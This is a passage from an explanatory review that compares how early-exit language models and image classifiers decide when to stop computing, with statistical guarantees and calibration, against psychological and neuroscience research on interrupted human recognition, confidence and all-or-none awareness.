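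### What a statistical guarantee covers

A different approach tests the complete rule instead of its separate checkpoints. The best-known early example is the system that Schuster and colleagues built on their eight-layer model, called CALM. It computes a score after each layer, such as the difference between the two highest token probabilities, and outputs the token once the score reaches a threshold. Mistakes near the start of a text do more damage because more tokens follow them, so CALM lowers its threshold as the text grows:

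threshold at token t = 0.9λ + 0.1 · e^(−τt/N)

N is the maximum length, τ controls how fast the threshold falls, and λ is the basic setting. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold starts at 0.82 and ends at about 0.72.

When a token exits early, the skipped layers have no cache entries for it, so CALM copies the exit layer's state to each skipped layer, which computes its own entries from the copy. To test this, Schuster and colleagues made the model exit at the first layer whose top token matched the full model's, so that only the copying could change the text. The model used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, compared with 38.32 for the full model. When they copied the exit layer's cache entries instead of its state, the score fell to 23.02.

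CALM chooses λ by running the whole system on a set of calibration prompts. It starts with a strict setting and works downwards. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the average loss on new prompts is above a tolerance ε. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and averages ℓ̂ over n calibration prompts, with ℓ̂ below ε, a simple p-value is

p = exp[−2n(ε − ℓ̂)²]

With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.05, a measured loss of 0.01 gives p = 0.04, while a loss of 0.02 gives p = 0.17. If the cutoff is 0.05, the first setting passes and the second fails, although both losses are below the tolerance. CALM stops at the first failure and keeps the last setting that passed. In practice, it uses a tighter bound than the one behind these p-values.

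The resulting guarantee is

P(average loss on new prompts ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a chosen failure probability, 5% in the experiments. The outer probability refers to the random choice of calibration prompts, and the average is over new prompts from the same source. The loss can be the difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text, or the increase in error against reference answers. The selection effect in the two-checkpoint example can't escape this test, because the measured loss comes from the answers at which the rule actually stops.

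With a tolerance of 0.05 for the increase in error, CALM used an average of 1.73 layers per token for summaries and 1.96 for translations, with estimated speedups of 3.5 and 2.7 times. But the total arithmetic per token rose, because CALM computed probabilities for the whole vocabulary after each layer. It was still faster because the next layer could run during that computation.

Jazbec and colleagues make this approach less conservative. CALM counts the answers that stopping early makes worse but doesn't subtract the ones it makes better, and their performance gap does both. In the earlier set of 1,000 partial answers, continuing would correct 110 wrong answers and spoil 30 right ones, so CALM's loss is 0.11 and the performance gap is 0.11 − 0.03 = 0.08. With a tolerance of 0.10 and enough calibration data, only the performance gap would allow the model to stop.

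They also offer two strengths of guarantee. If R is the true average loss under the chosen threshold, the stronger guarantee has CALM's form, P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ. The weaker one is

E[R] ≤ ε

where the average E is over possible calibration sets. A particular calibration set can then give a threshold that exceeds the tolerance, as long as the average over all such sets does not. The weaker guarantee requires only a small correction to the measured loss R̂. For a loss of at most 1, the rule takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

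(n · R̂ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 100 calibration questions and a tolerance of 5%, the rule allows four errors instead of five.

Both versions assume that the calibration questions and the new questions are independent draws from the same distribution, and that later exits do at least as well on average as earlier ones. The second assumption can fail. Given the misleading examples that Halawi and colleagues used, GPT-J was more accurate when it stopped at a middle layer than when it ran to the end.

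Even when the assumptions hold, a bound on average loss does not guarantee calibrated confidence in each answer. Suppose that stopping early loses no right answers on 900 easy questions but turns 50 right answers into wrong ones on 100 hard questions. The average loss is 5%, so the system meets a 5% tolerance, but each hard question has a 50% chance of losing a right answer. Jazbec and colleagues' method can also use the Brier score as the loss. It then limits how much worse the probabilities become on average, but only relative to the full model's.

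The guarantee also covers only the stopping points the rule chooses. Jazbec and colleagues distinguish this from the anytime setting, in which something outside the model ends the computation. If a user interrupts a model before its score reaches the threshold, the bound does not apply to the answer.

### Applying the guarantee to written reasoning

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the same statistical framework to decide when a model should stop reasoning. They divide the reasoning trace into steps, average the last layer's activations over each step, and feed a compressed version to a linear probe. In the version that worked best on new datasets, the probe estimates the probability f that an answer given now would match the answer at the end of the full reasoning. The model stops once f, averaged over ten steps, reaches a threshold λ.

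In one example, the probe's estimate rose from 0.34 to 0.72 when the model first found the correct answer to a number problem. It fell to 0.48 while the model rechecked its work, then rose to 0.99 when the model got the same answer again. A threshold of 0.7 would have stopped the model before it rechecked its work, while a high threshold would have let it finish.

The guarantee has the same form as CALM's, but the loss is less obvious. If y is 1 when the early answer matches the final one and 0 when it doesn't, the loss is

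|y − f|

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration questions, the average of this loss at the stopping point is at most ε on new questions of the same kind. This quantity is the probe's average error, which is not the same as the share of answers that would have changed. It does limit that share, however. Every changed answer comes from a stop where f was at least λ, so it adds at least λ to the total loss, which gives

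share of changed answers ≤ ε / λ

For example, a tolerance of 5% and a threshold of 0.8 mean that at most 6.25% of answers would have changed.

The same loss is a poor test of calibration. Suppose 90% of the early answers match the final ones. A probe that always reports 90% has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, while one that always reports 100% has a loss of 0.10. The overconfident probe does better, which could not happen with squared error. So a threshold may pass this test even though the probability the probe reports is too high, even as a forecast of the final output.

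The method saved up to 60% of the reasoning tokens without losing accuracy on questions similar to the calibration data. This test had only 50 questions, so each was worth two percentage points and a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed. On AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH500, the method saved at most 20%, and on MATH500 it did no better than cutting every trace at a fixed length. Boppana and colleagues reported larger savings on MMLU with a probe of the final answer, but those questions were much easier.

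The version that predicted agreement with the final answer generally kept its error below the chosen level, even on the new datasets. Another version, trained to predict whether the answer was correct, exceeded that level because the model could not solve some of the test problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the agreement version also tended to shorten traces more on problems that the model got wrong even with its full reasoning. This is a sensible way to save computation, but the model may stop because it is stuck, and a user could easily mistake this for success.

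### Why better calibration need not improve stopping

Deciding when to stop requires more than confidence in the current answer. Suppose a layer answers two groups of 100 questions with 50% confidence in each answer, and gets 50 right in each group. The remaining layers would correct all 50 mistakes in the first group and none in the second. The confidence is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but no threshold on it can make the model continue on the first group and stop on the second, as it should.

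This is the central argument of Kubaty and colleagues, who define the ideal decision as follows:

stop if the current answer is right, or if no later exit would be right

Calibration concerns only the first condition, so a threshold on calibrated confidence wastes computation on "futile" questions. A system that stops well therefore needs one score for deciding when to stop and another for the confidence it shows users.

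Their theory also explains why calibrating every exit doesn't ensure that later exits are better. A layer that gives 90% confidence to half of its answers and 50% to the other half, and is right at those rates, is calibrated. A later layer that gives 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time is also calibrated, but its confidence is less informative. Extra computation helps reliably only if later layers divide the questions more finely than earlier ones, which ordinary calibration doesn't require.

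Recalibration may also have little effect for a simpler reason. If it keeps the answers at an exit in the same order of confidence, an engineer could stop on exactly the same questions by moving the threshold instead. When several exits share one threshold, recalibration can still change how many questions stop at each exit, but this may make the system's balance better or worse.

Kubaty and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with several exits. They compared ordinary confidence, confidence recalibrated by temperature, and a small network trained to predict the ideal decision. The network's inputs are the five highest probabilities at the current exit and the probabilities that earlier exits gave to the same categories. These are the results for one classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, at three limits on computation.

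| Stopping score | ECE | Accuracy at 25% of full computation | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.21 | 71.4% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Recalibrated confidence | 0.02 | 71.9% | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| Prediction of the ideal decision | 0.15 | 73.3% | 75.7% | 75.6% |

Recalibration removed nearly all the calibration error but raised accuracy by half a point at most. The trained network did better at every limit, although its score was much worse calibrated to whether the answer was right. On two larger ImageNet classifiers, recalibration slightly lowered accuracy at the tightest limit and raised it at the other two.

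Kubaty and colleagues also deliberately made the calibrated CIFAR-100 classifier overconfident. The overconfident version balanced accuracy and computation better than the calibrated one, presumably because its higher confidence led it to stop sooner on pictures where continuing would not have helped.

The differences are mostly small, and all the experiments used images. Predicting whether later computation will help may be harder in a language model, especially during written reasoning, which can continue in many ways. The ideal decision also ignores how much computation a correct answer would take, so it treats a correction at the next layer the same as one at the last.

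## What happens when human recognition is interrupted?

Psychologists interrupted people long before engineers stopped language models early, and for a similar reason. They wanted to know what information a person has before recognition is complete. They have no readout to apply halfway through a person's thinking, so most of their methods force an early answer and measure how often it is right. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first such evidence about choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer. Their accuracy varied systematically with the time they took.

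### A tone, a time limit or a second image

In the response-signal procedure, a word or picture appears, and a tone follows after an unpredictable delay. The person must answer as soon as the tone sounds. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* describes the usual rule, under which researchers accept only answers given within about 300 milliseconds of the tone. Since people can't tell how long they will have, they start every trial in the same way. The drawback is that people who decide before the tone must wait to answer, so their response times don't show when they decided.

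With a deadline, people know the time limit in advance, and it usually stays the same for a whole block of trials. Someone who has only 300 ms can settle for weaker evidence from the start, so a deadline changes the person's strategy as well as the time available. Dambacher and Hubner (2013) still found similar results when they tested deadlines and tones on the same people and the same task. Heitz describes the agreement as surprisingly good, although performance tended to be lower with the tone. Listening for a tone probably takes some attention away from the task.

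In backward masking, the experimenter shows a picture for a fraction of a second and then puts a patterned image, called a mask, in the same place. The visual system can go on processing a picture after it has left the screen, and the mask disrupts this processing. The person can still take as long as they like to choose an answer.

When researchers vary the delay before the tone, accuracy usually follows a standard curve:

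d′(t) = λ · (1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that

The measure d′ ("d-prime") is 0 at chance and rises as people get better at telling two kinds of stimulus apart. Someone who answers "word" to 84% of words and 16% of nonwords has a d′ of about 2. The onset δ is when accuracy first rises above chance, β is the rate of improvement, and λ is the ceiling. If the onset is 300 ms, the ceiling is 3 and 1/β is 200 ms, d′ is 1.9 at 500 ms, 2.6 at 700 ms and 2.9 at 900 ms. As *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* points out, accuracy always reaches 63% of its ceiling at δ + 1/β, which is 500 ms here.

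A single time limit can't separate these three quantities. Heitz and a colleague asked people to name the middle letter of strings such as HHSHH under deadlines from 200 to 700 ms. People with high and low working memory started from about the same point and reached about the same ceiling, but accuracy rose faster in the high group. A test at one intermediate deadline would have shown that one group did better without showing why.

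### Separating finished answers from guesses

A smooth accuracy curve doesn't prove that knowledge builds up smoothly. Suppose recognition is all-or-none and happens at a random moment between 300 and 700 ms on each trial. When a tone sounds at 400 ms, recognition has already happened on 25% of trials. If people guess at random between two options on the rest, accuracy is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%. It rises steadily, to 75% at 500 ms and 87.5% at 600 ms, even though nobody ever had partial information.

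*The Dynamics of Cognition and Action* (Meyer, Irwin and colleagues, 1988) introduced speed-accuracy decomposition to deal with this problem. The method randomly mixes two kinds of trial. On regular trials, people answer when they are ready, taking just long enough to be nearly always right. On signal trials, they do the same unless a tone sounds first, in which case they must give their best guess immediately. People can't tell at the start which kind of trial it is, so the regular trials show how long they need to finish and how accurate their finished answers are.

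On a signal trial, then, the response is either the finished answer or the guess, whichever comes first. The experimenter can't tell which of the two a given response was, but can work out the mixture across trials.

The timing comes first. Let R be the share of regular trials answered by a certain moment, S the share of signal trials answered by then, and G the share of guesses that would be ready. A signal trial is still unanswered only if neither process has finished. If their finishing times are independent,

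1 − S = (1 − R)(1 − G), so G = (S − R) / (1 − R)

If people have answered 40% of regular trials and 70% of signal trials by 500 ms, then G is 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%.

Repeating this for every moment gives the full spread of guessing times. From that and the regular trials, the researcher can calculate w, the share of signal trials on which the finished answer wins, and a, the accuracy of those answers. The accuracy of the guesses, g, follows:

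observed accuracy = w · a + (1 − w) · g, so g = (observed accuracy − w · a) / (1 − w)

Suppose finished answers win 40% of the races and are 95% accurate. If accuracy on signal trials is 80%, the guesses must be right 70% of the time, so people had useful partial information. If it is 68%, the guesses are right half the time, so the intermediate accuracy comes from mixing finished answers with uninformed guesses, rather than from partial information.

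The calculation works only if the guess and the normal process don't affect each other. The guessing times estimated in *Modern Mental Chronometry* (Meyer, Osman and colleagues, 1988) support this assumption. They moved earlier when the tone came earlier, but their distribution kept much the same shape. The method removes finished answers from the average, but averaging can still hide sudden changes. If people jump from no information to partial information at different moments, the average accuracy of their guesses will still rise smoothly.

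### Words and anagrams

In the simplest application, people decided whether a string of letters was a word, like MAID, or a nonword, like BROP. The tone came after one of six delays, averaging 100 to 275 ms. Guesses grew steadily more accurate with time, reaching nearly 85% at the longest delay with no sign of a plateau, compared with about 95% for finished answers. Someone interrupted partway through reading a word therefore usually knows something about it.

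A small change in the task gave a different curve. People saw two strings and decided whether they were the same kind, such as the words MAID and ROCK, or different kinds, such as the word COAT and the nonword WASK. After the earliest tone, guesses were about 53% accurate, although the fastest finished answers came only about 50 ms later and were highly accurate. After the later tones, guesses levelled off at about 68%, compared with 93% for finished answers. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the comparison passes through an intermediate step, perhaps because every part of this task has a yes-or-no result.

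The plateau is clearer than the step up to it. One tone came at about 150 ms and the other four between 425 and 575 ms, so nobody measured what happened between 150 and 425 ms. The psychologist Ratcliff also showed that evidence that accumulates gradually but noisily can produce an apparent plateau. Meyer and colleagues reply that other features of their results count against this explanation.

Anagrams gave the most abrupt result. Kounios and Smith (1995), in *Speed-accuracy decomposition yields a sudden insight into all-or-none information processing*, chose anagrams because the Gestalt psychologists had proposed that insight arrives suddenly. In two experiments they found little or no partial information, so a person interrupted just before solving an anagram does about as well as one who has barely started. Smith and Kounios (1996), in *Sudden Insight*, report the same for two anagram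 experiments and note that all previous research using speed-accuracy decomposition had found some partial information.

The difference is probably that half-processed letters can already look more or less like a word, whereas a wrong arrangement of an anagram gives few clues to the right one. Something may still happen in the brain before the solution, but the result means that the person can't use it to choose an answer. Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right* reports that people who solve problems by insight tend to give no answer until the solution comes to them, rather than guess. If they were made to guess earlier, calibrated confidence would stay near chance until the solution came and then jump.

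### Recognising partly hidden objects

Masking experiments show that the need for further processing depends on the picture. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, showed people objects for 25 to 150 ms and asked whether each was an animal, a chair, a face, a fruit or a vehicle, so chance accuracy was 20%. On some trials, only scattered patches of the object were visible. Without a mask, people were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when about 10% was.

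A noise mask shown straight after the picture impaired recognition of whole objects only at the shortest exposures. With partly visible objects, it severely reduced accuracy at exposures up to 100 ms. Shortening the exposure did much less harm when no mask followed, so the main problem was too little time to process the picture after it disappeared, rather than too little time to see it.

Recordings from inside the brain also suggest that recognizing partial objects takes extra processing. Tang, Buia and colleagues (2014), in *A role for recurrent processing in object completion*, tested 18 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. The patients correctly classified 95% of whole objects and 79% of partial objects, which were on average 18% visible. For whole objects, electrical activity began to distinguish the categories after about 155 ms. For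 partial objects, it did so 117 ms later by one measure and 158 ms later by another. When the whole and partial pictures had equal contrast, the delays were 73 and 93 ms.

The delay was not significant in early visual areas and was larger further along the visual pathway. Tang and colleagues therefore attribute it to recurrent processing, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones and neurons within an area exchange signals. In their own masking test on ten volunteers, the mask had no effect at exposures longer than 100 ms.

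In the 2017 experiments, the mask tended to impair 33 people's recognition more for pictures that had produced later brain responses in the patients, a separate group. The correlation was weak (0.37), but measuring different people and taking the brain timings from single trials would both weaken it. The mask might instead damage the early trace of a picture, but that doesn't easily explain why people still recognize whole objects after the same mask, unless whole objects contain so much spare information that the damage doesn't matter.

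### Does awareness arrive all at once?

The brain responses to partial objects varied in timing from trial to trial, with a single peak in the distribution. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence builds up gradually. Global workspace theory makes a different claim about awareness. On this theory, a stimulus becomes available for report through ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining spread of activity across the brain. Below the threshold, the stimulus may still be processed, but the person can't report it. (Some researchers have since looked for ignition in language models.)

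Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues tested this with sound in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021). Twenty people listened for vowels in continuous noise while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The researchers varied the vowels' loudness around the threshold at which people could just hear them. If awareness is gradual, a vowel at the threshold should produce an intermediate response, but if ignition is all-or-none, the same vowel should produce a strong response on some trials and almost none on others.

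Average activity can't distinguish these possibilities, because a half-and-half mixture of strong and weak responses has a middling average too. The variation between trials can. If a share π of trials is in the strong state, d is the distance between the two states' averages, and σ² is the ordinary variation within each state, then

variance = σ² + π(1 − π) · d²

All-or-none responses should vary most at the threshold, where half the trials ignite. With σ = 1 and d = 3, the variance is 3.25 at that point, compared with 1.43 when 5% or 95% of trials ignite.

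Sergent and colleagues found that a gradual model best described listeners' brain activity until about 250 to 300 ms after a vowel. From then until 700 ms, a two-state model usually described it best, with a probability above 95% that it was the best model for more listeners than either alternative. Listeners' ratings of how well they had heard the threshold vowels also fell into two groups, one near 0% and one above 50%. Using a model fitted without any reports, the researchers could predict whether a listener would report hearing a vowel, with an AUROC above 0.75.

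The two states might have come from deciding what to report, so the researchers also played the sounds to the same people in separate sessions while they did unrelated tasks. A large late brain wave typical of such experiments disappeared, but the burst of variation remained, at a somewhat higher loudness. When the researchers occasionally asked listeners what was on their minds, activity 250 to 700 ms after the sound helped predict whether they would say it was the sound.

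This is strong evidence against the gradual model tested, in which responses scatter around a smoothly rising average, but weaker evidence against gradual processing in general. A gradual process can also split responses into two groups if random fluctuations affect the signal before a steep but continuous rise in activity, because the rise turns small differences at the threshold into large ones. The experiment also didn't interrupt the listeners, so it doesn't show how well they would have answered at 200 ms.

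### The case for graded awareness

In other experiments, people report many intermediate experiences. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* shows that a model with only continuous quantities adequately accounts for how clearly people say they see something. It also lists conflicting results. Ratings bunched at the two ends of the scale in a number task with masking and for words in the attentional blink, the brief period after noticing one item when people often miss the next. But people gave intermediate ratings to masked words, shapes, moving dots and faint patterns, and also in a follow-up to the attentional-blink experiment.

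Part of the disagreement may come from the scales. According to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, several studies used a 21-step scale with labels only at the ends, while researchers who see awareness as graded developed scales to capture intermediate experiences, such as the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which includes "brief glimpse" and "almost clear experience". But *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* points out that someone who chooses "brief glimpse" might be dimly aware of the picture or fully aware of a dim picture, and that current methods can't tell which.

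One compromise between the two sides is that awareness is gradual for simple features and all-or-none for meaning. *Development of emergent processes and threshold of consciousness with levels of processing* describes an experiment with coloured numbers, in which awareness rose more gradually with exposure when people judged a number's colour than when they judged its value. But the type of content can't be the whole explanation, because *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* found that awareness of a scene's general content became more graded when a second task took up more attention.

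A much larger test also went partly against the workspace theory. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) agreed on the predictions in advance with supporters of both theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* summarises the results from 256 participants. The workspace theory predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture disappeared, but the researchers didn't find it. The same areas had responded strongly when the picture appeared, so the recordings were sensitive enough to detect activity there. A central prediction of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another, also failed.

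Researchers disagree about how much this counts against ignition. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for similar experiments on monkeys and mice, argues that the theory makes no strong prediction about a disappearance that doesn't matter for the task, because the animal may not notice it. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. In any case, the failed prediction was about the end of a stimulus, not the beginning, which is what the evidence from threshold sounds covers.

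### Confidence in a rushed answer

People usually become less confident when they have less time, but not always by the right amount. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, people solved visual reasoning puzzles with no time limit, in 20 minutes or in 10. Accuracy was 0.59 standard deviations lower with the 10-minute limit than with no limit, and confidence was 0.69 lower. Calibration requires confidence to fall with accuracy, but these units don't show whether average confidence matched the percentage of right answers in any condition.

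*The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* measured calibration in nurses judging simulated patients. Time pressure had no significant effect on their accuracy, average confidence or overall calibration, but it raised confidence in easy cases and lowered it in difficult ones. People are often underconfident on easy judgments and overconfident on hard ones. If these nurses were too, both changes may have been improvements. The pressure may also have been too mild to do much harm. In perceptual tasks, stronger demands for speed reduce discrimination.

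The timing of the confidence question matters as well, because the brain keeps processing a stimulus after the person answers. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people reported the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards one of two targets about 20 cm away. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move. People sometimes changed course on the way, and switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. They must have been using information that had reached their eyes before they moved but had not yet affected the decision.

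Late evidence of this kind makes confidence more informative. *Post choice information integration* (2015) varied how well people could perceive the stimulus after they had chosen, which changed how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Since people had already chosen, only later processing can explain the effect. *Dynamics of postdecisional processing of confidence* (Yu, Pleskac and Zeigenfuse, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion from three studies.

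In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, models that let evidence accumulate after the decision fitted 13 of 15 patients better than models that stopped at the decision. Patients formed their confidence an estimated 0.30 seconds after choosing. Those who seemed to wait longer had better discrimination (correlation 0.73).

A confidence rating given half a second after a forced guess therefore describes a different state from the one that produced the guess. Someone might guess "word" at the tone, realise at once that it was a mistake, and give the answer 10% confidence. That rating would be well calibrated, but it wouldn't show how sure the person was when interrupted. To measure that, the experimenter has to collect the answer and the confidence at the same time. Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues did this in *A common mechanism underlies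 changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (2016), and concluded that simple processing delays can explain why confidence sometimes doesn't match accuracy.

*Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* uses the same delays to explain two findings that seem to contradict each other. A clear stimulus makes people less confident in their errors if they rate their confidence after answering, but more confident if they answer and rate at the same time. After an error, the evidence still being processed tends to show that the answer was wrong, and a clear stimulus supplies more of it. People who rate their confidence as they answer know only that they gathered enough evidence to answer and how long it took. Clear stimuli lead to faster answers, including wrong ones, and people treat speed as a sign that they are right.

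More time after the answer doesn't always help. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* found that people who were confident in a first choice gave more weight to later evidence that agreed with it, so a confident early mistake is harder to correct. *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations* found that the effect of a longer wait before the response cue differed between fast and slow responders, and reversed between a simple visual task and a more complex one.

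Researchers have also used the speed of confidence ratings as evidence that confidence keeps developing after a choice, since people often give high ratings faster than low ones. *Confidence response times* (Chen and Rahnev, 2023) undermines that argument by showing that, in three large data sets, people were fastest with whichever rating they used most, whether high or low. Experiments that alter what people can perceive after the choice remain the better evidence, because they don't depend on rating speed.

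## Where do interrupted models and interrupted people differ?

People and neural networks both tend to answer better when they have longer to work. *SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022) compared the two by giving 148 people and four networks the same pictures to recognise. The networks are image classifiers, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models.

People sorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. There were eight viewing conditions: colour, greyscale, three levels of noise and three of blur. People had to click on a category when a beep sounded, between 500 and 1,500 ms after the photograph appeared. The delay stayed the same throughout a block of trials, so they knew how long they had, as with a deadline. The photograph stayed on the screen, unmasked, until they answered.

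For the networks, computation is used in place of time. Each network has five stopping points, which Subramanian and colleagues paired in order with the five beeps. A network's third answer is matched with the 1,100 ms beep only because both come third. No independent evidence shows that the network's answer and a person's answer at that beep reflect the same amount of processing.

Human accuracy rose gradually from near chance to about 75%. One network's accuracy hardly changed after its first exit, and another's improved slowly over a narrow range. A cascaded network, in which later blocks of layers start processing partial results before earlier blocks have finished, matched people most closely. A version without this overlap also came close. Both versions were trained to make each early answer predict the later ones, and that training may matter more than the overlap.

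Noise and blur lowered people's accuracy but left the steepness of their curves almost unchanged, whereas the steepness of every network's curve changed with the difficulty of the pictures. The comparison covers accuracy and timing but not confidence, so a network could match the human curve exactly and still give 99% confidence at every exit.

### Layers and human response times

For language models, some of the closest evidence comes from reading. People slow down at words they don't expect, and a model's surprisal at a word predicts part of the delay:

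surprisal = −log p(word | earlier words)

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to compute surprisal from every layer of 21 models, and repeated this with the tuned lens for 14 of them. They measured how much each layer's surprisal improved predictions of human data over a baseline that included word length and frequency.

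The table shows the improvement for one set of stories that people read in two ways. In self-paced reading, they press a button to see each new word. In the Maze task, they choose which of two words continues the sentence. The figures are gains in log-likelihood with the logit lens, averaged over the models and multiplied by 1,000.

| Human measure | Lowest fifth of layers | Second | Middle | Fourth | Top fifth |
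|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze task | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

Other data sets showed a similar contrast. Lower layers tended to fit how long people's eyes first rest on a word, about 200 ms, while higher layers tended to fit the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 ms after a word appears.

Kuribayashi and colleagues offer the explanation that layers differ in how much context they use. The surprisal of lower layers resembles that of a simple model that sees only the previous word, and the Maze task probably makes people use more context than ordinary reading does. Lower layers therefore may not correspond to earlier moments in reading, because a layer might match how much of the sentence a reader is using rather than how long they have been processing the word.

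The pattern did not extend to several other measures, such as the time people spend on a word when they return to it. In eye-tracking data from 13 languages, the best-fitting layers tended to be higher than in the English data. For one set of N400 recordings, the lowest layers fitted best with the logit lens and the highest with the tuned lens, so the apparent timing depended on which lens was used.

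Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked at the whole path through the layers. One of their tests asks for the capital of a state or country. For Illinois, the correct answer is Springfield, but Chicago is tempting. At each layer ℓ, they used the logit lens to compute

Δ_ℓ = log p_ℓ(Springfield) − log p_ℓ(Chicago)

A negative value means the layer favours Chicago. On questions with a tempting alternative, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 favoured the wrong city at intermediate layers and the right one by the end. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the wrong city throughout, while the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the right one throughout.

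Hu and colleagues turned these paths into summary measures, such as the layer after which the correct answer stays ahead. In many cases, adding these measures to the final layer's probabilities improved predictions of human accuracy, response times, typing corrections and mouse movements. Hu and colleagues did not try to match particular layers to particular moments.

Word frequency could explain some of the similarity. Chicago is the larger city and presumably the more common word, and Gupta and colleagues found that lower layers favour common words. People may also think of Chicago first because it is more familiar. The model and the person would then share a bias towards familiar names, but they might not resolve the conflict in the same way.

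In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested whether people and a network called VGGT could find the odd one out among three images, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object. VGGT had learned to predict depth and camera position, with an estimate of its own uncertainty, but had never trained on this task.

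Bonnen and colleagues measured how much more confident VGGT was about the pair it judged to match than about the other pairs, and sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin. Human accuracy was 63.0% in the lowest-margin group and 92.5% in the highest, and the correlation across groups was 0.83. They also identified a "solution layer" for each trial, the earliest layer from which VGGT's choice stayed correct, and they report that readouts from the model predict human reaction times.

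Calibration compares a model's confidence with its own accuracy, so confidence can correlate with human performance and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model is 99% confident on questions that people answer quickly and 95% confident on those they answer slowly. If it gets 90% of the first group right and 60% of the second, its confidence correlates with human speed but is too high for both groups.

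Another limitation of the solution layer is that a researcher can identify it only after the model has finished, and only by knowing the correct answer, so an engineer couldn't use it to decide when to stop. The similar measure that Hu and colleagues use has the same limitation.

### Two countries in one word

Ignition offers a more specific comparison. In global workspace theory, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness should produce either a strong response or almost none. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by giving Claude sentences about visiting a country, in which one word was a mixture of two countries. They mixed the vectors that enter the first layer:

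e = (1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

If B is Spain and A is France, α = 0.3 gives a word that is 70% Spain and 30% France. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. For each combination, Gurnee and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded how far the state at each layer had moved from its position for pure B towards its position for pure A. In symbols, this is

share = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

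The share is 0 for pure Spain and 1 for pure France. In the early layers it rose smoothly with α. From about layer 38, roughly a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them. The Jacobian lens starts to give coherent words at about the same layer.

The sharpening took many layers. The range of α over which the share went from 10% to 90% shrank steeply between about layers 21 and 42. An abrupt response to the input at one layer can therefore develop gradually over earlier layers.

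Gurnee and colleagues then examined the most ambiguous mixture for each pair. In the early layers, the shares for different sentences clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, the shares in the part of the state that the Jacobian lens reads had split into two groups, one near 0 and the other near 1. In much of the remaining state, the shares were still near 0.5 and split only later.

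This looks like Sergent and colleagues' result with barely audible vowels, but the variation has a different source. A listener can respond differently to the same vowel on different trials. In the model, the same sentence with the same mixture gives the same state every time, so the two groups come from differences between sentences. Suppose each sentence switches from Spain to France over a range of 0.1 in α, and the midpoints of these switches are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. At α = 0.5, about a quarter of the sentences would be partway through their switch and the rest would be near one end or the other. The shares would fall into two groups even though each sentence's share changes continuously with α.

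Gurnee and colleagues sent early results to Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they find many similarities with the theory but write that "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated". They call for an experiment that varies the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of an image. If ignition occurs, the verbalizable states should switch on at a threshold, while earlier layers should respond in proportion to the contrast. In a note added later, they accept that the mixed countries produce a rapid change to an all-or-none state.

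The mixed-country result doesn't fully replace the proposed test. Raising α makes one country stronger and the other weaker, so the model always has some country to represent. The vowel experiment varied the strength of a single sound, and the alternative to hearing it was hearing only noise. A system could choose quickly between two strong candidates and still respond gradually to a single weak one.

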